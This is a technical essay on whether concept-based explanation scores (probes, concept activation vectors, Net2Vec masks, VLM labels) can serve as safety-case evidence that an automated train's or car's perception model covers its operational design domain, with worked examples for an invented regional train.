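# Concept-based explanations as evidence that a perception model covers the operational design domain of an automated vehicle or train

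## The operational design domain, the perception model and the claim to be shown

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, surroundings and objects for which a manufacturer designs an automated car or train. Because no such vehicle works everywhere, whoever approves it needs to know its limits, for example that it can run on motorways but not in towns, or in rain but not in snow. Often a neural network processes the vehicle's camera images and must recognise the objects in the ODD, such as a child, a cyclist or a tree across the track, whether at noon or in fog.

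Concept-based explanation techniques compute a number for a human concept, such as "child" or "fog", from the internal workings of such a network. If a high number meant that the network had learned the concept, a manufacturer could go through the ODD and show an assessor that the network had learned every item in it. This is attractive because the usual evidence, a count of right and wrong answers on test images, doesn't show how the network reached those answers. But a safety claim based on the number requires several steps of reasoning, and each step needs its own support.

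### What an ODD lists

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016 (SAE International, 2021), the engineering document that also sets the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". One of its examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

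Drive Pilot is a commercial Mercedes-Benz system that takes over the driving in motorway congestion. According to *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* (Shakeri, 2024), as of April 2024 the driver could switch it on only on an Autobahn in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnel. The system asked the driver to take over again in heavy rain, snowstorms or heavy fog, and at construction sites.

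The boundary of an ODD is less strict than such a list suggests. SAE International gives the example of a highway driving system that requires clear lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the system may continue briefly by other means, such as using a digital map or following the vehicle ahead, and prompt the driver to take over only if the lines stay unclear for longer.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives a more formal account. It describes the surroundings by a set of attributes, whose sets of possible values are *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on up to *D*ₙ. The operational domain is the product *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ, which contains every possible combination of values, and the ODD of a particular vehicle is a subset of it. That subset may be infinite, so the developer specifies it with finitely many statements,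 each comparing one attribute with one value, such as road type = motorway, pedestrian present = false, or speed ≤ 60 km/h. Shakeri also objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy", because a taxonomy classifies attributes of the world, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever an engineer swaps a sensor. The objection is fair, but the standards bodies have kept the phrase.

They have produced several such taxonomies. BSI (2020), the British standards body, published its first, PAS 1883, in August 2020, and the international standard ISO 34503:2023 built on it. The new edition of PAS 1883, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is now a guide to applying the ISO standard and leaves out whatever the ISO text has replaced.

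The ISO standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts ODD entries (an entry is one item on the list, such as "cyclist" or "snow") under three headings:

- **Scenery elements** are the parts of the surroundings that stay in place. Traffic lights and movable bridges count, although they change.
- **Environmental conditions** are weather, particles in the air, light, and also the vehicle's radio and data connections.
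- **Dynamic elements** are movable objects and actors, from pedestrians to the vehicle itself.

ISO distinguishes the ODD, which specifies the vehicle, from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will run. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition covers everything that can occur there, so developers must define the boundary objectively and build in a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it. They must also compare their test scenarios with the ODD definition to see how much of it the tests cover.

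As of November 2024, railways had no equivalent of ISO 34503, according to *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024). The paper proposed one, adapting the three ISO headings to tracks, signals and switches and adding a fourth for operational tasks such as shunting or letting passengers on and off. In May 2025 the German standards body DIN published DIN DKE SPEC 99004:2025-05, *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025). It keeps to the three ISO headings, and obstacle detection is the first of its three worked use cases. However, it sets no requirements for the ODD that a safety function needs, and it lists the detection of persons in a hazardous area as an example of what it leaves out. The specification therefore gives rail engineers a common vocabulary for what an obstacle detector may encounter, but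 it does not specify how good the detector has to be.

### Trains without a driver

Railways grade automation from 0 to 4 according to who does which task (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon). At grade of automation (GoA) 0, the driver runs on sight and does everything. At GoA 1, the driver still drives, but over a route secured by an interlocking system. At GoA 2, the system drives while the driver watches the track. At GoA 3, there is no driver in the cab, but a trained attendant on board can step in after a fault. At GoA 4, the train needs no staff on board. GoA 3 is officially "driverless" and GoA 4 "unattended", though in everyday speech both are called driverless.

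The Port Island line in Kobe opened with GoA 4 in 1981. GoA 4 has since spread mostly on closed networks, where fences, tunnels and platform doors keep people off the track, so no onboard system needs to recognise a person ahead. Open regional lines have level crossings, footpaths and trees. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (H, McD and colleagues, 2025) attributes the slow progress on these lines largely to perception and the problem of assuring it.

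At GoA 4, the system has to take over what German operating rules call monitoring the track, in which the driver looks for objects on and beside the rails and for people who might be hit. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon add that the system must classify what it detects, because a wagon waiting for coupling and a person on the track require different reactions.

A train's braking distance at normal line speed often exceeds the range of its sensors, which limits what on-board perception can achieve. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon conclude that it suits only trains that run on sight, or particular moments such as entering a station. At higher speeds the system can sound the whistle or report a collision, but it can't stop the train in time. H and colleagues made a small check of the distances involved. British drivers need to see a signal for 4 to 8 seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means 220 to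 440 metres. A detector based on OSDaR23, a public railway dataset, produced no valid detection of green signals at 400 metres. The test was minimal, and OSDaR23 was intended more for obstacles and tracks than for distant signals, but the result gives an idea of how few pixels an object fills at that range.

Engineers use a neural network for this task because nobody can write down rules for recognising a child on the track from pixel values. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels consists of about 6.2 million numbers. Which of them the child alters, and how, depends on the distance, the clothing, the posture, the light and whatever stands between the child and the camera. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so a detailed specification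 is impossible. Engineers therefore collect images, label the objects in them by hand, and use training to find a function from image to answer.

### What a label and an accuracy figure leave open

A perception model is a neural network that turns camera or other sensor data into detected objects, free space or similar outputs. The image passes through a series of layers, each of which uses adjustable weights to compute new numbers from those it receives. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. During training, a program repeatedly compares the final output with the labels people gave the images and adjusts the weights to reduce the error across the whole collection.

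This procedure does not require the activations to correspond to the words in an ODD. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch distinguish the distribution that people describe in terms such as weather, road features and traffic participants from the distribution of raw sensor data, which is all that the network receives. The difference between a description in words and a computation on pixels is usually called the semantic gap.

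A class label only partly bridges the gap, because it can merge several ODD entries, and the average for the class can then hide poor detection of a smaller one. Suppose a detector with a class "person" finds 98% of the people in a test set of 10,000, of whom 200 are children (the numbers are invented). If the 200 people it misses are 100 adults and 100 children, it has missed half of the children, but the 98% in the test report does not show this. Abrecht and colleagues give a real example of such merging. When electric scooters appeared on the streets, many datasets had no class for their riders, and a detector would generally classify them as pedestrians.

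A careful developer would fix this by counting children separately, but a second problem would remain. If most of the people on the track in the training images are maintenance workers in orange vests, a network can do well on similar test images by responding to orange. Neither the correct labels nor the correct count would show what the network relied on. As long as the test images resemble the training images, the figure will look the same whether the network responds to people or to orange.

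Abrecht and colleagues point out that a test set is only a sample of the ODD, so any figure computed on it is an approximation, and the sample may differ from the real domain in systematic ways. It also contains few examples of rare events. Ordinary training gives every image the same weight, while safety engineers consider severity as well as frequency, so a rare event with grave consequences can matter as much to them as a common one with mild consequences.

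A concept is a property that people can name and mark as present or absent in an image. "Child" and "fog" are both concepts, although no obstacle detector outputs "fog". A concept score is the number that an explanation method assigns to one concept for one model. Some methods measure how well the concept can be read from the model's activations, and others measure how much the model's output changes with the concept.

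A manufacturer would present such scores in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined context. For an automated vehicle, the ODD supplies much of that context, and ISO expects manufacturers to write their ODD definition with the safety case in mind. The system is the whole vehicle, and the perception model is one part of it. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the difference with a stop sign of a kind the network has never seen. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the perception is wrong but the vehicle still behaves correctly.

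### A regional train with thirteen entries

The example used from here on is an invented regional train that runs at GoA 4 with a forward-facing camera and a perception model that detects obstacles on the track. It runs on sight, slowly enough to stop within the camera's range. Its ODD lists six objects (adult, child, cyclist, car, fallen tree, large animal), three light levels (daylight, dusk, darkness) and four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog, snow), which makes 13 entries. Listing "child" means accepting that a child may be on the track and that the model has to detect the child. In Shakeri's terms, light is an attribute with three permitted values, weather is an attribute with four, and each object is a separate attribute that may be true or false.

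A real ODD would be far longer, and its entries would not fall into such tidy groups. In the rail taxonomy of Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon the thirteen end up in these places:

| Entries | Heading | Subheading |
|---|---|---|
| adult, child, cyclist | dynamic elements | vulnerable users |
| car | dynamic elements | street vehicles |
| large animal | dynamic elements | animals |
| fallen tree | scenery | accidents |
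| daylight, dusk, darkness | environmental conditions | illumination |
| rain, snow | environmental conditions | weather |
| fog | environmental conditions | particulates |
| clear | none of its own | absence of rain, fog and snow |

The taxonomies also give numerical limits for conditions that the example describes only in words. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon adopt ISO's five-grade rainfall scale, which runs from light rain (below 2.5 mm an hour) to a cloudburst (above 100 mm an hour). They grade snowfall by visibility and class it as "heavy" when visibility is below 500 metres. Day means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux.

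A cell combines one object, one light level and one kind of weather, for instance "child, darkness, fog". The example has 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 cells. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon list no combinations of weather conditions in their taxonomy, but they insist that developers consider such combinations in design and testing.

### The argument in five premises

Suppose the manufacturer of this train has a concept score for every entry and wants to use the scores in the safety case to show that the train is acceptably safe in its ODD. This argument depends on five premises, and it needs all of them because each builds on the one before.

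1. **ODD entries can be expressed as concepts.** For each of the 13 entries there is a property that people can mark as present or absent in an image: this picture shows a child, that one shows fog.
2. **A high score shows that the model encodes the concept.** If "child" scores high, the activations carry information that separates images with a child from images without one.
3. **The model's output depends on the concept in the right way.** A child on the track leads the detector to report an obstacle, and fog does not make that report disappear.
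4. **Adequate scores over the whole list amount to coverage.** Coverage is the share of ODD entries or cells that meet a stated criterion. With a minimum score as the criterion, 13 entries out of 13 would be full coverage of the entries.
5. **Coverage supports the claim that the system is safe in the ODD.** The manufacturer enters the result for the perception model into the safety case as evidence about the whole train, including its brakes, its speed and its fallback.

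## Turning entries of the operational design domain into concepts

An ODD describes its entries in words, but most concept-based explanation methods start from two sets of images, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Somebody therefore has to choose both sets for an entry such as "child" or "fog". The score reflects whatever separates the two sets, so what it means depends on how the images were chosen.

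### Defining the entry

It is hard to define a term such as "pedestrian" in writing precisely enough to apply it to images. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with an attempt to define a pedestrian as having legs, a torso, arms and a head, but nobody can specify a leg in pixels either. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests that "person" may come closer to what the requirement intends. It treats the dataset as part of the specification, so the dataset has to be as correct, complete and consistent as a written specification would be.

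*Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components* (Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) was an early proposal for restoring a written standard. Engineers would state explicitly what a concept such as "pedestrian" includes, then use that statement as a benchmark for finding gaps in the training data and the finished model. Concept scores are one possible tool for checking the model. If the benchmark includes wheelchair users, for instance, an engineer can test whether the network's activations distinguish them from other people.

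In a follow-up, *A multi-level semantic web*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) collected 1,207 distinct words associated with "pedestrian" in books, dictionaries and encyclopaedias, kept those closest in meaning and linked them in a web of terms. "Wheelchair" was in the web but missing from their sample of COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs. They added 608 images of people in wheelchairs, retrained a standard object detector and tested it on 106 further images. Recall, the share of labelled people that the detector found, rose from 0.872 to 0.943. Precision, the share of its detections that were correct, rose from 0.153 to 0.764.

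Before retraining, the detector's recall for people in wheelchairs was already 87%, so the gap in the data had not produced an equally large gap in the model's performance. Some of the gain in precision may come from a labelling convention, because the test required a single box around person and wheelchair together, which the original detector had never learned to draw. The team also labelled the same training images with separate boxes for person and chair, and it is unclear from the word "pedestrian" which version is right.

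*CADE* (Barzamini and Rahimi, 2022) automated the comparison and found missing or under-represented variants of concepts in three common driving datasets. On average, about 75% of the topics the software generated were relevant, so a person still has to check the list.

Engineers must also judge how finely to divide an entry, and Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* notes that they have no guidance on the right level of detail. The 13 practitioners interviewed for *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) reported that they were unsure what "good weather conditions" means, that they had no standard way to tell when an ODD is complete, and that their colleagues often left assumptions undocumented. For railways, Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) have since developed a method for defining and maintaining an ODD and for providing evidence that the ODD is sufficiently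 complete and consistent. They applied the method to a fully automated train.

The regional train's ODD includes the entry "child". A legal definition by age is of little use for labelling camera images, since many fourteen-year-olds are as tall as adults. If the manufacturer lists children separately because they are small, "a person under 1.30 metres" is a better definition, and annotators can apply it when they know the distance. The manufacturer could also separate toddlers, crouching children and children in dark coats. Splitting an entry makes sense where there is reason to expect that detection, or the harm from a miss, will differ. However, each variant needs its own images, and there are soon too few images of the rare ones.

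### Collecting the images

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) used 100 positive and 100 negative images per concept by default. Its library of 170 concepts covered objects, settings such as "street" and "snow", textures, and image qualities. For each concept, the researchers measured how accurately a classifier could tell positive from negative images using a network's activations, and they discarded the two concepts that scored below 0.7. Discarding concepts is reasonable in research on explanations, but in a safety case the concepts a network separates badly would be the most important result, so a railway manufacturer can't discard "child" for a low score.

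Negative images should be chosen as carefully as positive ones. If the positives show children on a track and the negatives show an empty track, the score measures whether the network registers a person. If the negatives show adults in the same places, it measures whether the network distinguishes a child from an adult. A report would label both scores "child". If the children all stand at level crossings while the negatives come from open line, the score may measure whether the network recognises level crossings rather than children.

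In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of images matters. For each of 32 concepts, they computed two concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the same scene-classification network, one from each of two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. A CAV is a direction in the network's activation space that separates images with the concept from images without it. The vectors separated the images well, scoring over 85% on average, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. But the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.078 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

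The team repeated the comparison with a method that attaches concept names to single neurons, and 60 of 123 neurons received very different names from the two collections. The method named neuron 239 "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mix of images causes the disagreement. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. They recommend using images that resemble the network's training data. This advice is incomplete for a safety case, because the claim concerns the ODD, which the training data may not resemble. A manufacturer would do better to compute each score on images that resemble the training data and on images that resemble the ODD, and report any disagreement.

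The same study found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, one explanation of "bathroom" used concepts such as "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The train's detector may therefore recognise "obstacle" without first recognising "child", even though that order seems natural to people.

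### Matching the ODD's words to dataset labels

Most manufacturers will want to reuse images that somebody has already labelled, and those labels rarely match the ODD. Fraunhofer's *Railway AI Systems* describes a software tool for this problem, the ODD Workbench. An engineer writes the ODD in a simple formal language, in layers:

- A taxonomy layer contains the terms and their attributes, and can build on other layers, such as a general one about people.
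- A restriction layer contains true-or-false statements about what the ODD permits.
- An instance layer gives the limits of each attribute, as ranges or sets of options.
- A mapping layer records which terms in two vocabularies mean the same thing, for instance an ODD term and a machine-learning label.

From the mapping, the tool can generate scripts that translate labels, and diagrams that show where the vocabularies overlap and where they leave gaps. If an engineer mapped the 13 entries of the example to the COCO labels, the result would look roughly like this:

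| ODD entry | COCO label | What the mapping leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| adult | person | same label as "child" |
| child | person | same label as "adult" |
| cyclist | person, bicycle | how to tell riding from pushing |
| car | car | nothing at this level of detail |
| large animal | cow, horse, bear and others | whether a sheep counts; deer have no label |
| fallen tree | none | needs new images or labels |
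| all light and weather entries | none | needs labels for whole images |

A script can convert the label "child" to "person" but not the reverse, because the annotators who used "person" never recorded which people were children. The mapping layer shows where this distinction is missing, and someone then has to look at the images again. A complete mapping shows only that labelled images exist for each entry, and does not involve the perception model.

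### Objects and conditions

Six of the 13 entries are objects and seven are conditions, and the two groups call for opposite behaviour. When a child appears on the track, the detector's output has to change. When fog appears and the child is still visible, the output should stay the same. Let *d*(*s*, *c*) be the detector's output for scene *s* in condition *c*. The two requirements are then:

*d*(track with child, *c*) ≠ *d*(track without child, *c*), for every condition *c* in the ODD

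*d*(track with child, fog) = *d*(track with child, clear)

Engineers call the behaviour in the second line invariance. In practice they would allow a small tolerance, because the detector's confidence and the exact position of its box always vary a little. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) derives the data requirements from the ODD, among other sources, and states the model's expected response to robustness problems as a separate requirement. "Fog" belongs in both, because the dataset must contain fog and the detections must stay nearly the same when it is present.

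This makes a fog score hard to interpret. Suppose the score is an encoding score, which measures how well an analyst can read "fog" from the model's activations. Each combination of score and detection performance is possible:

| | Detection holds up in fog | Detection fails in fog |
|---|---|---|
| **High fog score** | The network may correct for fog, or carry the information without using it. | Fog disturbs the detector, but a monitor could read the warning from the activations. |
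| **Low fog score** | The network may rely on features that fog hardly alters. | Fog disturbs the detector and leaves no readable trace. |

The score determines the row, but safety depends mainly on the column, which only a test on comparable foggy and clear scenes can determine. A manufacturer who required a high score for every entry would reject the working detector in the lower left cell and accept the faulty one in the upper right. A dependence score, which measures how much the output changes with the concept, is closer to what the manufacturer needs, but the desired value is usually near zero for "fog" and high for "child".

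Invariance also has a physical limit, because no network can detect a child that thick fog has hidden from the camera. Some component then has to detect the fog and slow the train, so its output must depend on fog. It may be a separate monitor or a second output of the same network. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) lists detecting the ODD, and detecting the exit from it, among the challenges that practitioners report. The ODD entry alone therefore does not determine which score would be good. The manufacturer also has to name the component and specify how it should respond.

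"Darkness" is also hard to turn into a concept, even though the rail taxonomy defines night as less than 1 lux, because a camera does not record lux. It adjusts its exposure, and the headlights illuminate part of the scene, so an image from a lit station at midnight can be brighter than one from a forest cutting at dusk. If annotators label images by time of day, the dark and non-dark sets will overlap in brightness. If they label by appearance, "darkness" will mean little more than "dark pixels", and almost any network will score high, since average pixel brightness would be enough to separate the sets. Such a score is almost no evidence on the question that matters, which is whether the detector still finds a child at the edge of the headlight beam.

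The example ODD has no entry for "snow-covered track". It lists "snow" as weather, meaning falling snow, which the rail taxonomy grades by visibility. On a bright morning after a snowfall, the weather is "clear", yet the rails and sleepers may be invisible. An obstacle detector must locate the track to determine whether a person is standing on it. The network should still locate the track under snow, and an ordinary layer of snow should not trigger an alarm. A deep drift, however, may be a real obstacle. The manufacturer has to add an entry for lying snow and specify the depth at which it counts as an obstacle rather than a condition.

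A partly hidden child combines both requirements. The model should respond to the child and keep responding as less of the child is visible. Annotators need a threshold for positive images, for example that at least a third of the body is visible. The negative images should contain the same bushes and platform edges without a child, because otherwise the score may measure the response to bushes. Body parts, which failed as a definition of "pedestrian", are useful for testing here. A detector that relies mainly on legs can do well on fully visible children and still miss one behind a low wall, and a single score for "child" would average the two cases.

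### Whether the human list is the right one

In 2024, Ryan and McDermid raised a more basic objection in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* They argued that a neural network operates in a domain of arrays of numbers, which differs fundamentally from the domain that people describe in an ODD. They warned that engineers who let the human description shape their tests will gain false confidence and miss safety problems. In one of their examples, a common detector classified a picture of street art on a building as a bus. They also cautioned against assuming that fog and rain, which are difficult for people, are equally difficult for a network.

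Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers still use the human list to design the network, but then examine the trained model to find out where it actually works, and use the gaps they find to plan safeguards. Engineers would retrain the model only when a gap is dangerous and nothing else can deal with it more effectively. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is.

They are right about the network, but an ODD also imposes an obligation. The train must not hit a child, whether or not a clear pattern in the activations corresponds to "child". An assessor can only judge that obligation in terms of children, tracks and weather. Ryan and McDermid acknowledge this when they write that their method needs a translation from the network's internal model into something close to the real world. Concept scores are an attempt at such a translation.

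This reply only partly answers the objection. Concept scores cover only the concepts that somebody thought to test. If the detector fails when low sun reflects off wet rails, the scores for "daylight", "rain" and "clear" may all look fine, because no term in the ODD describes the region of pixel values where the failure lies. The list is therefore a sound source of requirements, but it does not help much in finding unexpected failures. To find those, engineers have to start from the detector's errors and work back to a description.

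### Labels from a vision-language model

Engineers can use a vision-language model (VLM) to avoid the expense of labelling thousands of images for every entry. One kind of VLM, such as CLIP, learns from captioned images to place images and text in one space, where matching pairs lie close together. An engineer can then compare a new image with the phrases "a railway track in fog" and "a railway track in clear air" and choose the closer one. Another kind takes an image with written instructions and answers in text. Researchers call this method zero-shot because neither kind needs a training set for "fog".

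Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested the text-answering kind on an unusually detailed list of 232 concepts, partly from the ISO taxonomy, with ten images for each. The list contains 96 scenery elements, 55 road markings, 27 traffic signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", such as signs that are hard to read. Each image has only one label, although it may show several concepts, so the researchers could measure recall but not false alarms. They left out moving objects such as pedestrians and vehicles, and most images show daytime scenes.

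The instructions made a large difference. When GPT-4o received all 232 terms as a flat list, its recall was 0.40. The best instructions split the task among five imaginary experts, for weather, signs and so on, and told each to reason through defined criteria before answering. This raised recall to 0.73, at a cost of more than 24,000 tokens of text per image. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered recall to 0.36. With the best instructions, the researchers then compared four models:

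| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

On a second dataset with fewer and coarser categories, all four had a recall above 0.9, which again shows how much recall depends on the level of detail. Ünal and colleagues consider 0.73 insufficient for an onboard sensor that decides whether a vehicle is still inside its ODD, but good enough for offline work under human supervision, such as auditing a route. Newer models may do better. Because the study tested no people or animals and little darkness, it does not show how well any of these models would label the regional train's entries.

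One such offline use is sorting recordings into concept datasets, where the missing false-alarm rate matters. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show fog, and the VLM finds 720 of those. If it also labels 5% of the 9,000 clear images as foggy, the fog set will contain 720 foggy and 450 clear images. More than a third of the set would be wrongly labelled, and any score computed from it would describe a mixture of foggy and clear images, so a person has to check the set before anyone uses it.

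Even a perfect VLM would provide evidence only about the images, because it is a separate network from the train's perception model, with its own training data. It can label every foggy image correctly while the obstacle detector, which may not have been trained on fog, misses the child in each one. To learn about the detector, engineers have to run the sorted images through it and examine its activations and output.

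## Scores for whether the model encodes a concept

An encoding score measures how well a simple rule can sort images with and without a concept, using only the activations of one layer. For example, engineers can run the detector on a set of images with a child on the track and a matching set without, and record the layer's activations. If the rule sorts these images correctly, the layer separates the two sets in a form that is easy to read. Premise 2 of the manufacturer's argument depends on such scores.

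### A linear classifier on one layer

Imagine a layer that computes only two numbers per image. Two images with a child give (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two images without a child give (1, 3) and (2, 4). The rule "child if the first number is larger than the second" sorts all four correctly. A real layer computes hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the rule keeps the same form. Let **a** be the list of activations for an image, **v** a list of weights of the same length, and *b* a constant. The rule answers "child" when

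**a** · **v** + *b* > 0

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the small example, **v** is (1, −1) and *b* is 0.

This rule is a linear classifier, called a probe when it is attached to a trained network. Training adjusts the weights until the rule classifies as many of the example images correctly as possible. The resulting weights **v** are the CAV. The CAV is perpendicular to the flat boundary between "child" and "no child" in activation space, and points towards the images with a child.

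The score is the probe's accuracy on new images. If the probe correctly classifies 90 of 100 new images with a child and 84 of 100 without one, its accuracy is 174 out of 200, or 87%, where guessing would give 50%. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives a usual range of 80 to 95%. TCAV uses the probe's vector to measure how the output responds to the concept, so it gives a dependence score.

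Testing the classifier on new images is essential because a layer can have more activations than there are training images. With 512 activations per image and 200 training images, for example, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training images perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The restriction to a linear rule matters just as much, because the pixels already contain all the information about the child that any later layer could contain. With enough images and a powerful enough probe, an engineer could read "child" from the raw pixels, but the probe would then be a second detector. An encoding score therefore measures how easily a deliberately weak probe can extract the information, not whether the information is present in the strict sense. "The model encodes the concept" should mean only that such a probe can extract it easily.

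### From filter maps to a mask

A whole-image probe produces one output per image and doesn't show which part of the image it relied on. A probe for "child" might respond to the platform behind the child. Net2Vec, which Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2018, produces an output for each location in the image.

Each layer of a convolutional network has many filters, and each filter produces a map, a coarse grid with one activation for each region of the image. For a given concept, Net2Vec learns one weight per filter, multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, converts the sums to values between 0 and 1, and keeps the positions above a threshold. The result, enlarged to the size of the image, is a mask that marks where the concept appears. This is the linear rule described earlier, applied at every grid position with the same weights.

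An engineer scores the mask by comparing it with one that a person has drawn. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one. If the true mask has 200 pixels, the predicted mask has 180 and they overlap in 120, the union is 200 + 180 − 120 = 260 pixels and the IoU is 120/260 = 0.46. The share of correct pixels would be a useless measure here. In a full HD image of about 2.1 million pixels, this prediction gets 140 pixels wrong and an empty mask that misses the child gets 200 wrong, so both are 99.99% correct.

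A report that uses IoU still has to specify the formula. The closely related Dice coefficient divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two mask sizes. For the same two masks, it gives 240/380 = 0.63, while IoU gives 120/260 = 0.46. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) proves that the two measures always rank predictions in the same order, so neither is better. But a manufacturer who reported 0.63 without naming the measure would make the mask look much better than one reported with its IoU.

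How the engineer combines images matters more for safety. Net2Vec's usual score pools the pixels of all test images before dividing. In this invented test of two images, the method marks a child near the camera almost perfectly and misses a distant one:

| | True mask | Predicted mask | Overlap | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near child | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.90 |
| Distant child | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
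| Both, pixels pooled | 10,200 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.88 |

The average of the two separate IoU values is 0.45. Missing the distant child barely lowers the pooled score, although a train most needs warning of that child. A safety case should therefore report the score separately for each distance range.

### Schwalbe's tests on object detectors

Most early work on concepts used networks that assign one class to a whole image. Schwalbe, who wrote her thesis at the car supplier Continental, wanted to apply concept analysis to object detectors, using large images and concepts as small as an eye. She built on Net2Vec because it is linear, works on an already trained network and treats every image position alike. According to Schwalbe, the result was the first successful application of concept analysis to state-of-the-art convolutional object detectors.

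This required many changes to the original method, which included a step that took a lot of computation to remove noise from the activation maps. She also considered the method's loss, the error that training reduces, a poor choice. She tried several alternatives, including one that optimises IoU directly and one that concentrates training on the pixels the probe still gets wrong. She also let the probe use a window of the map, sized to the concept, instead of a single position, and combined several probes into an ensemble.

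She applied the method to the detectors SSD (in two versions) and EfficientDet D1, and to DeepLabV3, which assigns a class to every pixel. Her concepts included the digits on German traffic signs and human body parts such as eyes, arms and legs in COCO photographs. She also compared the directions of the vectors for different body parts in three networks, because one would expect related parts to have related vectors.

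COCO has no masks for body parts, only points that mark joints and facial features. Schwalbe drew circles around these points and lines between them, and scaled both by the person's estimated height in the image. She notes that the estimate assumes standard adult proportions, so it makes children too tall and their eyes too large. She warns against using such masks to train models for critical applications.

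The same problem affects the score. If the drawn circle has a radius 25% larger than the child's real eye, its area is 1.56 times as large, and a prediction that covered the eye exactly would have an IoU of only 1/1.56 = 0.64. A probe that had learned to draw the same oversized circles would score higher. For the group that matters most to the regional train, the score would partly measure how closely the probe follows the rule used to draw the circles.

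Schwalbe also found a use for encoded concepts that doesn't require the detector to rely on them. A rule such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" links a concept that a probe can find to an object that the detector should report. If the probe finds eyes where the detector reports nothing, a monitor can raise an alarm. In her experiments, such rules uncovered a substantial number of the detectors' errors during operation. The monitor works because the network contains information that is missing from its output, so a detector with a high encoding score can still miss a person.

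### Concepts with several clusters

Using a single vector per concept assumes that the network represents all examples of the concept in roughly the same way. Schwalbe had already tested this assumption by training separate vectors for people of different apparent sizes. *GCPV* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) went further and computed a separate vector for each labelled object, choosing the filter weights that best reproduced that object's mask. It then grouped similar vectors step by step into clusters. The paper tested this method on SSD and on YOLOv5, another common detector.

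In YOLOv5, "car" formed three clusters, which corresponded to near, mid-distance and distant cars. If "child" also splits by distance, a single vector for it is a compromise between the clusters, and its score depends on how many near and distant children the test set contains.

When Mikriukov and colleagues clustered "car", "bus" and "truck" together, they got 18 clusters instead of the ideal three. On average, only 77% of the vectors in a cluster belonged to its most common category. One cause is that COCO's "truck" label includes pickups and vans, and some pickups ended up among the cars. An engineer who found "child" mixed with "adult" would have to look at the images in those clusters to determine whether the labels or the network caused the mixing.

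In the same study, Net2Vec reached IoUs between 0.35 and 0.62 for seven categories in one YOLOv5 layer. The average of the new per-object vectors scored higher for six of the seven and ranged from 0.46 to 0.68. These figures are on the high side because the researchers reported the best threshold for each category. Yet YOLOv5 was trained on exactly these categories and must distinguish them. The 0.46 in the worked example is therefore ordinary for a concept that a detector certainly encodes, and a manufacturer who required 0.8 for every entry would probably reject every detector. It makes more sense to compare the score for "child" with the scores for classes that the same detector demonstrably finds.

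Mikriukov and colleagues left out objects that fill less than 2.5% of the image, which is a serious gap for railway use. In a full HD image, 2.5% is about 52,000 pixels, roughly a person 144 pixels wide and 360 tall. A child at the far end of the train's braking distance would appear much smaller.

### Searching neurons by text

Probes can only test the concepts that someone has prepared images for. SemanticLens, by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, starts from the network's neurons and tries to name them. It works in steps:

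1. For each neuron, the software collects the images in a dataset that activate it most strongly. About 30 were enough in the tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
2. It crops each image to the part that caused the activation.
3. A VLM such as CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron.
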